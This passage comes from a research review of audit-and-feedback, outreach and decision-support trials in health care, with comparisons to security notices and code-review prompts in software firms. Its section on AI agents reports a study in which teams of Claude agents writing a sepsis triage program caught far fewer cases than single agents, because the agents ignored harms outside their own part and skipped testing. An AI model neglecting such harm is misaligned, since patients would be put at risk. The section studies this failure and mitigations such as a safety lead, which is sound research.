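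Visitors who first ask about the doctor's own practice, as Soumerai and Avorn's did, can fit their advice to that doctor, which a printed report can't do. Such conversations are easiest one to one. The doctor must also be able to carry out the advice in daily practice. Some visitors thought their job was only to present evidence, and Luetsch and colleagues warn that this view undermines the whole programme.

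The review is better at explaining why visits work than why they fail, because prescribing changed as intended in 27 of the 32 studies and the reviewers had few failures to compare. They also drew partly on their own experience of making visits and training visitors. Visits typically raise adherence by only about 5 percentage points, so either many doctors remain unpersuaded or persuasion isn't enough to change their practice.

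### Two theories of feedback

Feedback can make performance worse. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 effects from experiments on many kinds of task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative, more than chance would explain.

According to feedback intervention theory, the effect of feedback depends on whether it makes people think about how to do the task, whether they are doing it well enough, or themselves. The closer attention moves to the self, the less feedback helps. A list of five patients who need a blood test keeps a doctor thinking about the task, whereas a ranking of 38th out of 40 may make the same doctor think about being a bad doctor. The theory therefore predicts that action plans will help and that comparison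 with peers will reduce the effect.

Clinical trials contradict the prediction about peers, because in head-to-head comparisons feedback worked better when it showed recipients how they compared with others. Clinical feedback also seems to worsen performance less often than the feedback in the 1996 meta-analysis did, since only about a quarter of the results in Cochrane's current review showed no improvement or a decline.

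The theory predicts the effect of advice about the task itself more accurately. In the Scottish dental trial, a graph of prescribing worked better with a short text of clinical advice than alone. Kluger and DeNisi may also be right that a comparison hurts performance when the recipient takes it as a judgment. Trials rarely measure what recipients were thinking about, so they can show that the prediction about peers is wrong for most clinicians, but not whether the idea behind it is wrong.

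Brown and colleagues developed their own theory, CP-FIT, specifically for health care. They combined the interview studies with 30 existing theories, including Kluger and DeNisi's. In CP-FIT, feedback works as a cycle much like the chain above, except that it starts earlier, with the choice of a goal and the collection of data. If any step fails, the cycle stops. The theory contains 42 hypotheses about what helps, which Brown and colleagues condense into three propositions:

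- Professionals and organisations have limited capacity to deal with feedback, so it should demand little work or bring extra help.
- They have strong beliefs about how to care for patients, and feedback works better when it fits those beliefs.
- Feedback works best when it directly supports what clinicians do for individual patients.

The table compares some of the hypotheses with results from trials.

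| CP-FIT predicts that feedback works better when | Evidence from trials |
|---|---|
| Performance has room to improve | Supports it: effects are larger at low baselines |
| It compares recipients with others | Supports it, in direct comparisons |
| It covers individuals instead of teams | Supports it, but only across trials |
| It comes with an action plan | Mixed: an older analysis found a benefit only with an explicit goal |
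| Recipients control the outcome | Supports it: an English programme reduced risky prescribing but did not improve diabetes control |
| Recipients consider the data fair | Against it: adjusting for patient mix did not help in Ontario |
| Recipients see it as support, not punishment | Mixed: Cochrane's 2012 edition linked feedback from regulators to smaller effects, but Medicare's letters about a review cut quetiapine prescribing by about 11% |

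CP-FIT fits the trials better than the older theory does, but this is weak support because Brown and colleagues already knew the earlier trials and reviews when they developed it. Ivers, who led the Cochrane reviews, is one of the theory's authors. The results of the Ontario trial of adjusted figures came later, so they are a more demanding test, and they went against CP-FIT.

CP-FIT is also flexible enough to explain almost any result afterwards. *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions*, a study in intensive care, counts 70 factors that can influence the feedback cycle, and a disappointing programme will nearly always have got some of them wrong. The theory is more useful as a checklist, because a service that records how many people opened, believed and acted on its report can see at which step they drop out before it pays for a redesign.

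### Ceiling effects

Even a strategy that succeeds at every step can raise adherence only to a practical limit, which is usually below 100% because some patients refuse a treatment or can't safely have it. Suppose 12 patients in 100 should not or will not take a drug. If 80 already take it, 8 lapses remain, and a strategy that corrects a quarter of them gains 2 percentage points. In a practice where only 40 take it, 48 lapses remain, and the same strategy gains 12 points.

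This ceiling probably partly explains why effects are larger at low baselines. Ivers and colleagues suggest that a poor score may also motivate people more. If only the ceiling mattered, feedback would correct about the same share of lapses at every baseline, but if motivation also mattered, the share would be higher where performance was worse. Researchers can't use percentage-point gains to distinguish these explanations unless they also know how many lapses clinicians could have corrected.

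Feedback reports often ignore the fact that some patients cannot reach the target. Staff in American primary care described feeling helpless when many of their diabetic patients could not reach it despite everyone's best efforts. Brown and colleagues recommend letting clinicians exclude such patients from the figures, which makes the score fairer but also gives clinicians an easy way to inflate it.

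Voluntary programmes have less room for improvement because the doctors who join tend to perform well already. According to McCleary and colleagues, this was true of the doctors who signed up for the nursing-home report. Doctors who would benefit most from feedback may be the least likely to ask for it.

### Obstacles that attention cannot remove

Feedback and reminders work mainly by drawing attention to a lapse. They can help a clinician who forgot or didn't realise there was a problem, but they can't supply missing staff, authority or equipment. Suppose a hospital wants patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to get antibiotics within an hour. If 60% of late doses are late because the pharmacy is closed at night, feedback that made every nurse fully attentive would prevent at most 40% of the delays.

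Brown and colleagues found that changing how an organisation works often improved care more than efforts with one patient at a time. One hospital, for example, changed how it stored medicines, which made late doses less likely for every patient. Such changes usually need money and managers' support, which recipients of feedback may lack. Few services can invest as much as one English hospital, whose executives put about £25 million into its feedback system over ten years.

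Obstacles of this kind may also explain why clinicians ignore prompts. Kouri and colleagues found that the odds of clinicians using decision support were about five times higher when the system also dealt with other barriers to the practice, such as the cost of a medicine. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 22), since only 7 of the 58 systems in the analysis did this. But the pattern makes sense, because doctors have little reason to read advice about a medicine their patients can't afford.

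A service should therefore find out who can remove an obstacle before deciding who gets the feedback. Managers can change budgets and schedules but, as Ivers and colleagues note, may not directly control what clinicians do. In the sepsis example, whoever sets the pharmacy's hours should get the figures on late doses at night, and the nurses should get the figures on daytime delays.

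## Patient outcomes and costs: what a few percentage points are worth

Better adherence helps patients only if the practice improves their health, and few trials have checked whether patients' health improved. Where researchers have checked, the typical change is close to zero, which is roughly what a gain of a few percentage points in adherence should produce. Some programmes are still well worth their cost.

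### What the trials found about health

Decision support has the most data on patient outcomes. In 30 trials that reported clinical results as yes or no, Kwan and colleagues found a median improvement of 0.3 percentage points (interquartile range −0.7 to 1.9), while adherence rose by a mean of 5.8 points across all their trials. Blood pressure hardly changed, with a median fall of 1 mm Hg in the diastolic (lower) reading and a median rise of 1 mm Hg in the systolic.

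The median improvement of 0.3 points covers outcomes as different as reaching a cholesterol target and dying. An improvement of that size is trivial for a cholesterol target, but for deaths it would mean three lives saved per 1,000 patients. Sarkar and Samal call the result no significant improvement, but a median with an interquartile range is not a test of significance.

There is even less evidence on patient outcomes for the other strategies. Arditi and colleagues rated it as very low certainty for computer-generated paper reminders. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* gives the same rating for opinion leaders, based on three trials. According to SUPPORT Summaries (2017), most feedback trials in the 2012 Cochrane edition measured professional practice and only some also reported patient outcomes. The current edition omits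 patient outcomes. For outreach visits, *An open cluster-randomized, 18-month trial to compare the effectiveness of educational outreach* lists patient outcomes and costs among the gaps that Cochrane's reviewers wanted new trials to fill.

A few individual trials did find improvements in patients' health. Ivers and Foy describe a French trial in 40 surgical departments. Half the departments received quarterly charts of their own complications and had local champions trained to lead the response. Major adverse events fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the other departments, or nine per 1,000 operations, and deaths fell too. In South Africa, *Educational outreach to general practitioners reduces children's asthma symptoms* also found an improvement.

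### Why better practice may not show up in patients' health

Health nearly always improves less than adherence does, because a treatment helps only some of the people who get it. If a drug brought one in three patients to their blood pressure target, a 5.8-point rise in prescribing would bring only 1.9 more patients in 100 to target. Other practices have a much weaker link to health. Better documentation, which is the kind of practice decision support improved most, may not affect blood pressure at all.

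Trials are also far too small to detect most effects on serious outcomes. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 8%, and a programme raises its use from 50% to 55% of patients. The programme then prevents one death per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in prescribing, researchers would need about 1,600 patients in each group. To detect the change in deaths, they would need nearly 1.3 million in each group, more than in all 122 trials in Kwan and colleagues' review combined. Both numbers would be higher in a cluster trial.

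Short follow-up is another possible reason. *Systematic review of implementing stewardship activities to promote appropriate antimicrobial use* points out that antibiotic resistance may take longer to change than a study lasts. In the West Yorkshire trial, the package of feedback, visits and prompts had no clear effect on diabetes or blood pressure control after 11 months. But Willis, Collinson and colleagues (2020), in *An adaptable implementation package targeting evidence-based indicators in primary care*, doubt that a longer trial would have found one, because other trials had changed such outcomes in a similar time and the care that should have led to better control had not improved either.

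### Calculating the benefit

Trials of these strategies can rarely measure the effect on health directly, so a health service has to estimate it from the gain in adherence found in those trials and the benefit to each patient found in trials of the treatment.

benefit = patients affected × gain in adherence × benefit per patient properly treated

The table applies a gain of 5 percentage points to two practices, each with 10,000 eligible patients. One is prescribing ACE inhibitors, drugs that relax the blood vessels and prolong life, for heart failure. The other is starting patients with depression on a tricyclic, an older and cheaper type of antidepressant, instead of an SSRI, a newer type that English guideline writers of the time considered no better. The treatment effects come from *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals?* (Mason, Freemantle and colleagues,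 2001).

| Practice | Extra patients treated as recommended | Benefit per patient | Total health gain | Change in treatment costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor for heart failure | 500 | 0.48 life-years (0.30 to 0.64) | 240 life-years (150 to 320) | $517,500 more |
| Older antidepressant for depression | 500 | $75 saved, no health gain | None | $37,500 less |

The two programmes would look equally successful in a review of adherence, although one adds 240 years of life and the other saves the price of a few hundred prescriptions. The heart failure estimate assumes that the extra patients treated benefit as much as those in the drug trials did. They may benefit less, for instance if doctors had left them untreated because they were frail.

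The West Yorkshire trial is a real example of the same contrast. The package reduced risky prescribing by 1.1 points and raised blood pressure control by 1.3 points, although the blood pressure difference could easily be due to chance. Willis and colleagues estimated a lifetime benefit of 0.9 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per practice from the prescribing result and 13 from the blood pressure result. One QALY is a year in full health. Far more patients had uncontrolled blood pressure than risky prescriptions, so a gain of about the same size, if real, would be worth 14 times as much.

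### When it pays to change clinicians' behaviour

A treatment can be good value while a programme to promote it is not, because the programme costs money too. Mason and colleagues devised a way to combine the two:

cost per life-year of the programme = cost per life-year of the treatment + (cost of the strategy ÷ life-years it adds)

They applied it to a trial in which community pharmacists made outreach visits to English general practices in 1997 and 1998. Across all the guidelines in the trial, the visits raised adherence by 5.2 points from a baseline of 40%. For ACE inhibitors, the calculation runs as follows:

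1. The visits cost $608 per practice for each guideline. An average practice has about 55 patients with heart failure.
2. A gain of 5.2 points means that 2.8 more of them get the drug, at a cost of about $214 each for the visits.
3. Each of these patients gains 0.48 life-years, so the visits cost $446 per life-year.
4. The treatment itself costs $2,156 per life-year, which brings the total to $2,602.

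A year of life costs roughly $1,817 to $5,631, which is cheap even at the top of the range. Visits about antidepressants cost slightly more than they saved. The average practice has about 142 patients taking medication for depression, of whom 7.4 would switch, so the visits cost $82 for each patient who switches and save $75. In practices with only one or two doctors, where adherence rose by 13.5 points, the visits cost $70 per switch and saved a little money.

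These results depend on how long the effect lasts, which Mason and colleagues assumed to be one year. If it lasted two years, the visits would cost $41 and the antidepressant programme would save $34 per switched patient. If it lasted only six months, the visits about ACE inhibitors would still cost less than $900 per life-year. Mason and colleagues also left out the doctors' own time, reasoning that doctors are expected to keep up their education anyway. Counting it would make little difference for heart failure but would increase the antidepressant programme's loss.

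The gain of 5.2 points is another weakness because it is an average over several guidelines. The trial was too small to measure the effect on each one, and visits may work better for one drug than for another.

*What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (Heggie, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight later studies used this approach. Newer methods also compare the value of promoting a treatment with the value of more research on it, and some allow costs and benefits to change as more clinicians adopt the practice.

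### Recent evaluations of feedback and outreach

Only 6% of feedback trials include an economic evaluation, according to Conombo, Guertin and colleagues (2024) in *Implementation of an audit and feedback module targeting low-value clinical practices*. Ivers and Foy cite a review of 35 evaluations, most of which found that feedback could reduce costs and improve care. These findings are probably too favourable, because researchers may be more inclined to evaluate the costs of a programme that worked.

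The West Yorkshire package for risky prescribing was good value. It cost £2,439 per practice, on a deliberately high estimate, and £1,359 per QALY gained, far below the £20,000 limit Willis and colleagues used. They estimated a 79% chance that it was cost-effective. The blood pressure package also had a low cost per QALY, at £3,246, but its effect on patients was so uncertain that the chance it was cost-effective was only 52%. None of the packages saved money overall.

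Conombo and colleagues modelled a programme that had not yet started. It would extend the feedback Quebec's 57 trauma centres already receive to cover six kinds of unnecessary care, such as head scans for low-risk patients. If this care fell by 13.9% a year, an assumption based on Cochrane's 2012 edition, the addition would cost C$160 for each unnecessary test or consultation avoided, after deducting savings that range from C$89 for a head scan to C$296 for a whole-body scan. The programme is expensive mainly because the extra feedback costs C$135,363 and the province has only about 1,500 of these cases a year. It would be better value in the busiest centres alone. Elsewhere, it would be worthwhile only if the ministry valued sparing a patient a test at well above the test's price.

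Feedback to nursing-home doctors in Ontario roughly broke even, at best. Thavorn, Kumar and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Audit feedback interventions to address high-risk prescriptions in long-term care homes* that three rounds of reports on antipsychotics cost C$223,691, or C$838 per doctor who signed up. Nearly three quarters of this went on developing the reports. Every dollar spent saved C$1.02 in drug costs, with a confidence interval from C$0.51 to C$1.93. Thavorn and colleagues call this a good return and expect it to improve with more rounds, since the development cost is paid only once.

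That conclusion is too generous. The savings estimate comes from comparing doctors who read the reports with doctors who never signed up, and keen doctors may have been cutting antipsychotics anyway. When the comparison was with doctors who signed up but didn't read the reports, each dollar spent saved only about C$0.49. The calculation also seems to apply the savings to every nursing-home resident in Ontario, although only 28% of the doctors had signed up. If only those doctors' patients were affected, the programme probably lost most of its money. The letters to Ontario family doctors, at C$5.50 each, did much better because doctors didn't have to sign up to receive them.

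Outreach has produced some encouraging results, mostly in older studies. *Cost savings associated with improving appropriate and reducing inappropriate preventive care*, an analysis of outreach in Ontario, found that the visits saved the government about two dollars more per registered patient than they cost. Much of the saving came from stopping unnecessary tests and vaccinating older people. Extra mammograms and cervical smears cost more than they saved, but they could still be worth doing if they prevent deaths. In South Africa, visiting every doctor in the country once a year would add about 0.01% to the public health budget for each condition covered.

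### Important or disappointing

Researchers who largely agree on the numbers describe them differently. Cochrane's 2012 edition calls the effects of feedback "small but potentially important", and Willis and colleagues call their result on risky prescribing "modest but important at a population level". Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *How to use audit and feedback to improve patient care* (2025) ranks feedback among the most effective ways to support change in practice. Kwan and colleagues, by contrast, call the typical effects of decision support "disappointingly small" and want new ways of designing it.

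Some researchers have worked on both sides. Jeremy Grimshaw co-authored both the Cochrane feedback reviews and the decision support meta-analysis. Robbie Foy, who called feedback unreliable in 2005, co-authored the West Yorkshire trial.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side judges the gain. Kwan and colleagues compare it with the size of the problem, because most patients still miss out, while their opponents multiply it by the number of patients. Ivers and Foy report that when 316 practices received a version of the West Yorkshire feedback adapted to opioids, 15,000 fewer patients were given these drugs and the health service saved £0.9 million. That is about 47 patients per practice, a change few doctors would notice.

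Reaching a larger population strengthens the case for some strategies more than others. Once a service has built a report, sending it to twice as many doctors costs little more, so reaching more patients makes it better value. Outreach visits require someone to visit every practice, so doubling the number of practices doubles both the cost and the benefit, and the cost per life-year stays the same. A small effect from visits is therefore worth paying for across a country only if it is worth paying for in a single practice.

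Prompts cost almost nothing to send, but they use up clinicians' attention, and none of these evaluations put a monetary value on that. Kwan and colleagues accept that a small rise in vaccination or cancer screening is worthwhile. Where the benefit to patients is only presumed, they think a gain of a few percentage points may not justify the added alert fatigue and frustration. Considering whether the benefit is known or presumed is a better test than looking at the size of the gain alone, and it would rule out many of the prompts hospitals now use.

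## Field studies of software engineers

Software engineers and network administrators get prompts similar to those clinicians get, such as a notice that a machine is unsafe, a reminder that a colleague is waiting or a warning about the code they are writing. Outside researchers ran the trials of security notices, while companies testing their own tools ran most of the trials of reminders. None of these studies tested regular feedback on an engineer's performance over a period, so they are more like the clinical trials of reminders than those of audit and feedback.

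### Notices about security flaws

Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers steal a server's private keys. Three weeks after its disclosure in April 2014, researchers began emailing the operators of machines that were still vulnerable. They randomly split about 4,600 network contacts into two halves. The first got an email listing their vulnerable machines and linking to a recovery guide, and the second got the same email nine days later.

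After eight days, 39.5% of the half of operators notified first had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for notices. This 12.7-point gain is much larger than the median of 2.7 points for clinical feedback, but the measure is generous, because an operator with 50 vulnerable machines counted as a success after fixing one. Within a couple of weeks of the second half being notified, both groups reached about 57%. The trial therefore shows that notices speed up repairs, but not whether they raise the share of operators who ever make them.

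Full recovery from Heartbleed took several steps, and most operators stopped after the first. Among popular websites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10.1% replaced their security certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable machines got the software fix. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% reused the old private key, so the replacement gave them no protection.

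*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested notices about three less famous problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, firewalls that protected only some connections, and servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. The most effective notice was a detailed email in English sent directly to the network's contact. It raised the share of contacts who fixed anything by up to 11 percentage points over two weeks. Still, at most 18% acted, and many of those fixed only some of their machines.

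The notices made no difference for servers used in flooding attacks, whose operators had already received several rounds of warnings from other groups. The firewall comparison was not fully randomised because the researchers felt obliged to warn every operator before another team published the flaw. They used the repair rate from the weeks before the emails in place of a control group.

Sending the warning through an intermediary worked less well than emailing contacts directly. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of the contacts who got a detailed email had acted, compared with 3.1% when the researchers wrote to national computer emergency response teams and 1.4% when they asked the American team to pass the warning on. One national team said it had never received anything from the Americans. Translated emails did worse than English ones, apparently because some recipients thought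 a message in German or Dutch from an American university was a scam.

A month later, the researchers randomly assigned some of the contacts who had done nothing to receive either a second notice or no further notice. The second notice had no visible effect, but each group had only 92 to 202 contacts, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign in which researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, of which only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone who could act on them. When the owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. This means that at most about 2 in 100 reports led to a repair, since some owners might have fixed their sites anyway. The difference from the control group was statistically significant, but the researchers called it "marginal". After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

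Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues later ran an experiment on more than 24,000 web domains, reported in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, to explain why such campaigns achieve so little. Their introduction sums up the earlier trials in much the same way, saying that notices help a significant fraction of operators but that the vast majority of systems stay unpatched.

### Reminders about waiting code

At most software companies, a colleague has to review a code change before it takes effect. The author submits the change as a "pull request", which can wait for days if the reviewer is busy or forgets it. Microsoft built a tool called Nudge that predicts how long each request should take and posts a reminder when one is overdue.

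In *Nudge* (2020), Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues randomised 12,356 overdue requests at Microsoft to one of three groups. Requests stayed open for an average of 197.2 hours without a reminder, 112.6 hours with a basic reminder (43% less) and 77.7 hours with the full version (61% less). The full version also works out who is holding up the request, and waits if someone has just worked on it.

Meta tested a similar tool, NudgeBot, and found a much smaller effect. According to *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter's summary of the trial, about 15,000 developers worked with the tool for 28 days and 16,000 worked without it. The average time that changes waited for review fell by 6.8%, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Meta (2022) reports the same result, rounded to 7%.

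Part of the difference comes from what the companies measured. Microsoft counted only overdue requests, while Meta counted all changes, and reviewers at Meta dealt with the typical change within a few hours anyway. But even the share of changes at Meta that took more than three days fell by only 12%.

Microsoft randomised individual requests, which may explain more of it, because the same reviewer could have requests in different groups. If a reviewer handles one request a day and has two waiting, a reminder about one of them moves it to the front, so it waits one day and the other waits two. Comparing the two requests would suggest that the reminder halved the wait, although the total is still three days. Some of the 43% may come from reviewers handling some requests ahead of others in this way. Meta randomised clusters of developers who often reviewed one another's code, for much the same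 reason that health researchers randomise whole practices. Its smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a whole company would gain.

Meta also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change, to check that faster reviews did not mean less reading, and found no significant fall. At Microsoft, Maddila and colleagues measured how quickly pull requests closed, including those that the author abandoned, and asked developers whether the reminders were useful. Developers marked 44% of the basic reminders as helpful and 73% of those from the full version. Many complaints about the basic version came from authors who were waiting for someone else or had worked on the request the day before. Clinicians make similar complaints about irrelevant alerts, and Microsoft's results suggest that prompts can be more welcome when fewer of them go to the wrong person.

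Another trial at Meta dealt with changes that had no individual reviewer assigned. Authors often ask a whole team for a review, and each member may assume that someone else will do it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomised 12,500 authors. In one group, whenever an author had asked only a team, the system also assigned one person at random from the three most suitable reviewers. Changes then spent 11.6% less time waiting, and reviewers did not seem to rush. This effect was larger than that of NudgeBot's reminders, although the two trials covered different sets of changes.

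### Warnings about risky or faulty code

The studies so far mostly measured when people acted, but a safety programme usually needs them to act differently. A 2026 trial by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, comes closer to measuring that. Meta uses an AI model to estimate how likely each code change is to cause a serious failure. The researchers randomised more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5% to the usual process or a stricter one, in which the system assigned an extra reviewer. If the change's author tried to go ahead without that reviewer's approval or another safeguard, a message appeared and the author had to give a reason to continue.

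The share of changes that ended below the risk threshold was 9.56% higher under the stricter process, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Reviews took only 0.45% longer. These differences are relative, so if 30% of risky changes would have ended below the threshold anyway, the gain would be about 3 percentage points, close to the clinical results. The risk score also comes from a model, and Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether fewer failures occurred.

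A second trial kept the stricter process and tested a better method of choosing the extra reviewer. The chosen reviewers commented on 9.94% more changes and approved 7.77% more, but the share of changes that ended below the threshold did not differ significantly. Several trials of feedback design in health care likewise increased engagement without clearly improving the outcome that mattered.

Engineers at Facebook (now Meta) built Infer, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the team first ran Infer on the whole Android app every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the bugs it found to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer post its warnings as comments during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of them.

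This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the company was describing its own tool. Both the timing of the warnings and the selection of bugs changed. The nightly list covered bugs anywhere in the app, including old ones in code that the developer might never have touched. During code review, Infer normally showed only bugs that the current change had introduced. Developers gave both explanations, saying that they disliked switching tasks and that the listed bugs often had little to do with their work. The two rates therefore don't separate the effect of showing warnings at the right moment from the effect of showing them to the right person.

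Some tools go further and prepare the correction. Most software relies on components written by other people, and old versions often contain security flaws. Automated tools can submit a pull request that installs the newer version, so the developer only has to check and accept it. Mirhosseini and Parnin, in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, studied 7,470 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Projects with these automated requests upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without any such tool. But the projects had chosen whether to install one, and teams that did probably already cared more about updates.

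### Training and respected colleagues

There is much less evidence on strategies that rely on teaching or personal influence. A randomised trial of phishing training at a US health system, published in 2025, found only a very small difference between trained and untrained hospital staff in how often they fell for simulated scam emails. Because the trial studied hospital staff and phishing, it provides little evidence about training engineers to write safer code.

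Many software companies have "security champions", members of ordinary development teams who promote secure practice among their colleagues. No controlled trial of such a scheme seems to exist, so there are no results to compare with those for opinion leaders in health care. Companies also usually appoint their champions instead of letting colleagues nominate them.

One experiment tested whether the sender's reputation matters. Researchers sent reports of hacked websites to those responsible for them, using the name of an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Reporting a site made a clean-up more likely, but the choice of sender made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against opinion leaders, because an opinion leader is someone the recipient works with, not a well-known outside organisation.

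### How the effects compare with those in health care

The table summarises the main studies. "Own tool" means that a company's employees evaluated something the company had built.

| Prompt | Randomised? | Who tested it | Result compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about Heartbleed | Yes, by network contact | Outside researchers | 12.7 points more contacts began repairs |
| Notices about other network flaws | Yes, except for the firewall control group | Outside researchers | Up to 11 points more contacts began repairs; no effect for one of three flaws |
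| Reports to vulnerable websites | Had a control group | Outside researchers | Marginally more repairs |
| Microsoft's basic reminder | Yes, by request | Own tool | Overdue requests closed 43% sooner |
| Meta's NudgeBot | Yes, by group of developers | Own tool | 6.8% less waiting |
| One named reviewer at Meta | Yes, by author | Own tool | 11.6% less waiting |
| Extra reviewer for risky code at Meta | Yes, by code change | Own tool | 9.56% more changes ended below the risk threshold (relative) |
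| Bug warnings at Facebook | No, before and after | Own tool | Share fixed rose from near 0% to over 70% |
| Automated component updates | No, projects chose | Outside researchers | 1.6 times as many upgrades |

Only the security notices have results directly comparable with the clinical ones, and the best notices did better than typical feedback or reminders. A likely reason is that they identified a specific fault that operators may not have known about, and a single repair counted as success. A doctor who gets a prescribing report usually knows the guideline already and has to follow it with one patient after another. The notices had no effect where operators had already heard the warning, as with the servers used in flooding attacks.

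The reductions in waiting time are not comparable with gains in adherence, because the reviews would have happened anyway, only later.

Company trials may also overstate how well these tools work, because a company can choose which results to publish. All the company tools in the table succeeded, and Meta put its reviewer tools into general use. Rigby and colleagues did publish a mixed result for another tool, meant to spread reviews more evenly. Companies therefore publish some disappointing results, but nobody outside them knows how many similar trials failed.

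### Do prompts work better at the moment of decision?

Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that prompts work better when they arrive at the time of the decision, but the clinical evidence doesn't support a general rule. On average, on-screen prompts raised adherence by about as much as audit and feedback did, although feedback usually arrives long after the decision. The American BEARI trial on antibiotic prescribing provides a fairer comparison because it tested on-screen prompts and emailed feedback on the same task. One of its two on-screen prompts did about as well as the emails comparing doctors with their peers, and the other had no clear effect.

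The software studies suggest that a prompt needs to be relevant as well as timely. Developers fixed over 70% of Infer's warnings in code review, whereas clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions, often because they already know the risk. Infer's team thought that fewer than 20% of its warnings were false alarms. Accuracy alone wasn't enough, because developers ignored the nightly list, which was just as accurate.

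A company could fairly easily separate the effect of timing from that of relevance. It could randomise only warnings about newly written code to appear either during code review or as a task for the same developer the next day. If developers fixed about the same share in both groups, the success in code review would have come from choosing the right person and the right bugs rather than from the timing.

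### AI agents as recipients

In all of these studies the prompt goes to a person, which is becoming less common in software. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A warning about a bug may now go to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and a company can write a recommended practice into the agent's instructions.

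This avoids some of the problems that weaken prompts to people. A doctor may never open an email, but a company can make sure an instruction is in the text the agent works from. The agent may still not act on it, especially when several agents share the work.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what makes teams of agents deal with safety problems. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

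The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders who each had a separate part. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a single agent's behavior or from a team's results on another task.

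Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows estimates for the sepsis task across models, relative to an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of each gain disappears after allowing for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Set-up | More sepsis cases caught, in points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
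|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the document, a statement of the safety requirements, before dividing up the work. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable approach on both software tasks, although with one model it only partly closed the gap on the news task. On a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, a similar combination also worked best with the model that the researchers examined most closely.

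Several more obvious measures were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager eliminated the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, and they often ignored problems they found outside their own part or left them to another agent. The safety lead seems to work by changing this, while the document seems to make each agent more cautious within its own part.

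The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the lead and the document help. The researchers controlled which teams had a safety lead, but not which teams tested their programs, so testing may partly reflect that a team was more careful in other ways. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts. It had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgments even though it was instructed not to let that happen. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

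Code reviewers at Meta had a similar problem, and code changes moved through review faster when the system named one person instead of leaving the review to a team. The two effects differ greatly in size, but a review delay is also a very different failure from a badly designed medical program. Both results favour giving the job to a specific person over reminding everyone that it matters.

Gains may also be smaller than 25 or 30 points in ordinary use. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found teams to be less safe, which left a lot of room for improvement, and they set goals that could not be met together. They tested only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so this too is partly a company's study of its own product.

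Agents do make such trials much easier to run. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times, whereas researchers testing hospital feedback can run out of hospitals before they can detect a small gain. A company can compare several versions of an instruction before using any of them. It would need to repeat the comparison for each new model, because on the sepsis task the safety lead alone worked well with three models but unevenly with the other two.

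## AI companies: what public grading has changed, and what effect to expect

Outside organisations have graded AI companies in public since 2023. Their scorecards are a form of audit and feedback with peer comparison, because each company sees its result beside its rivals'. Scores have risen and fallen sharply, but much of this comes from changes in the graders' methods. There is also no control group of similar, ungraded companies. The clinical trials are still the better guide to what feedback could achieve inside a company, at least for practices that staff repeat many times.

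### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, measures how much companies disclose about their main AI models. It has 100 indicators, such as whether a company states how much computing power it used for training, or publishes the results of risk tests done before a model's release. Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, wanted to encourage disclosure as well as measure it.

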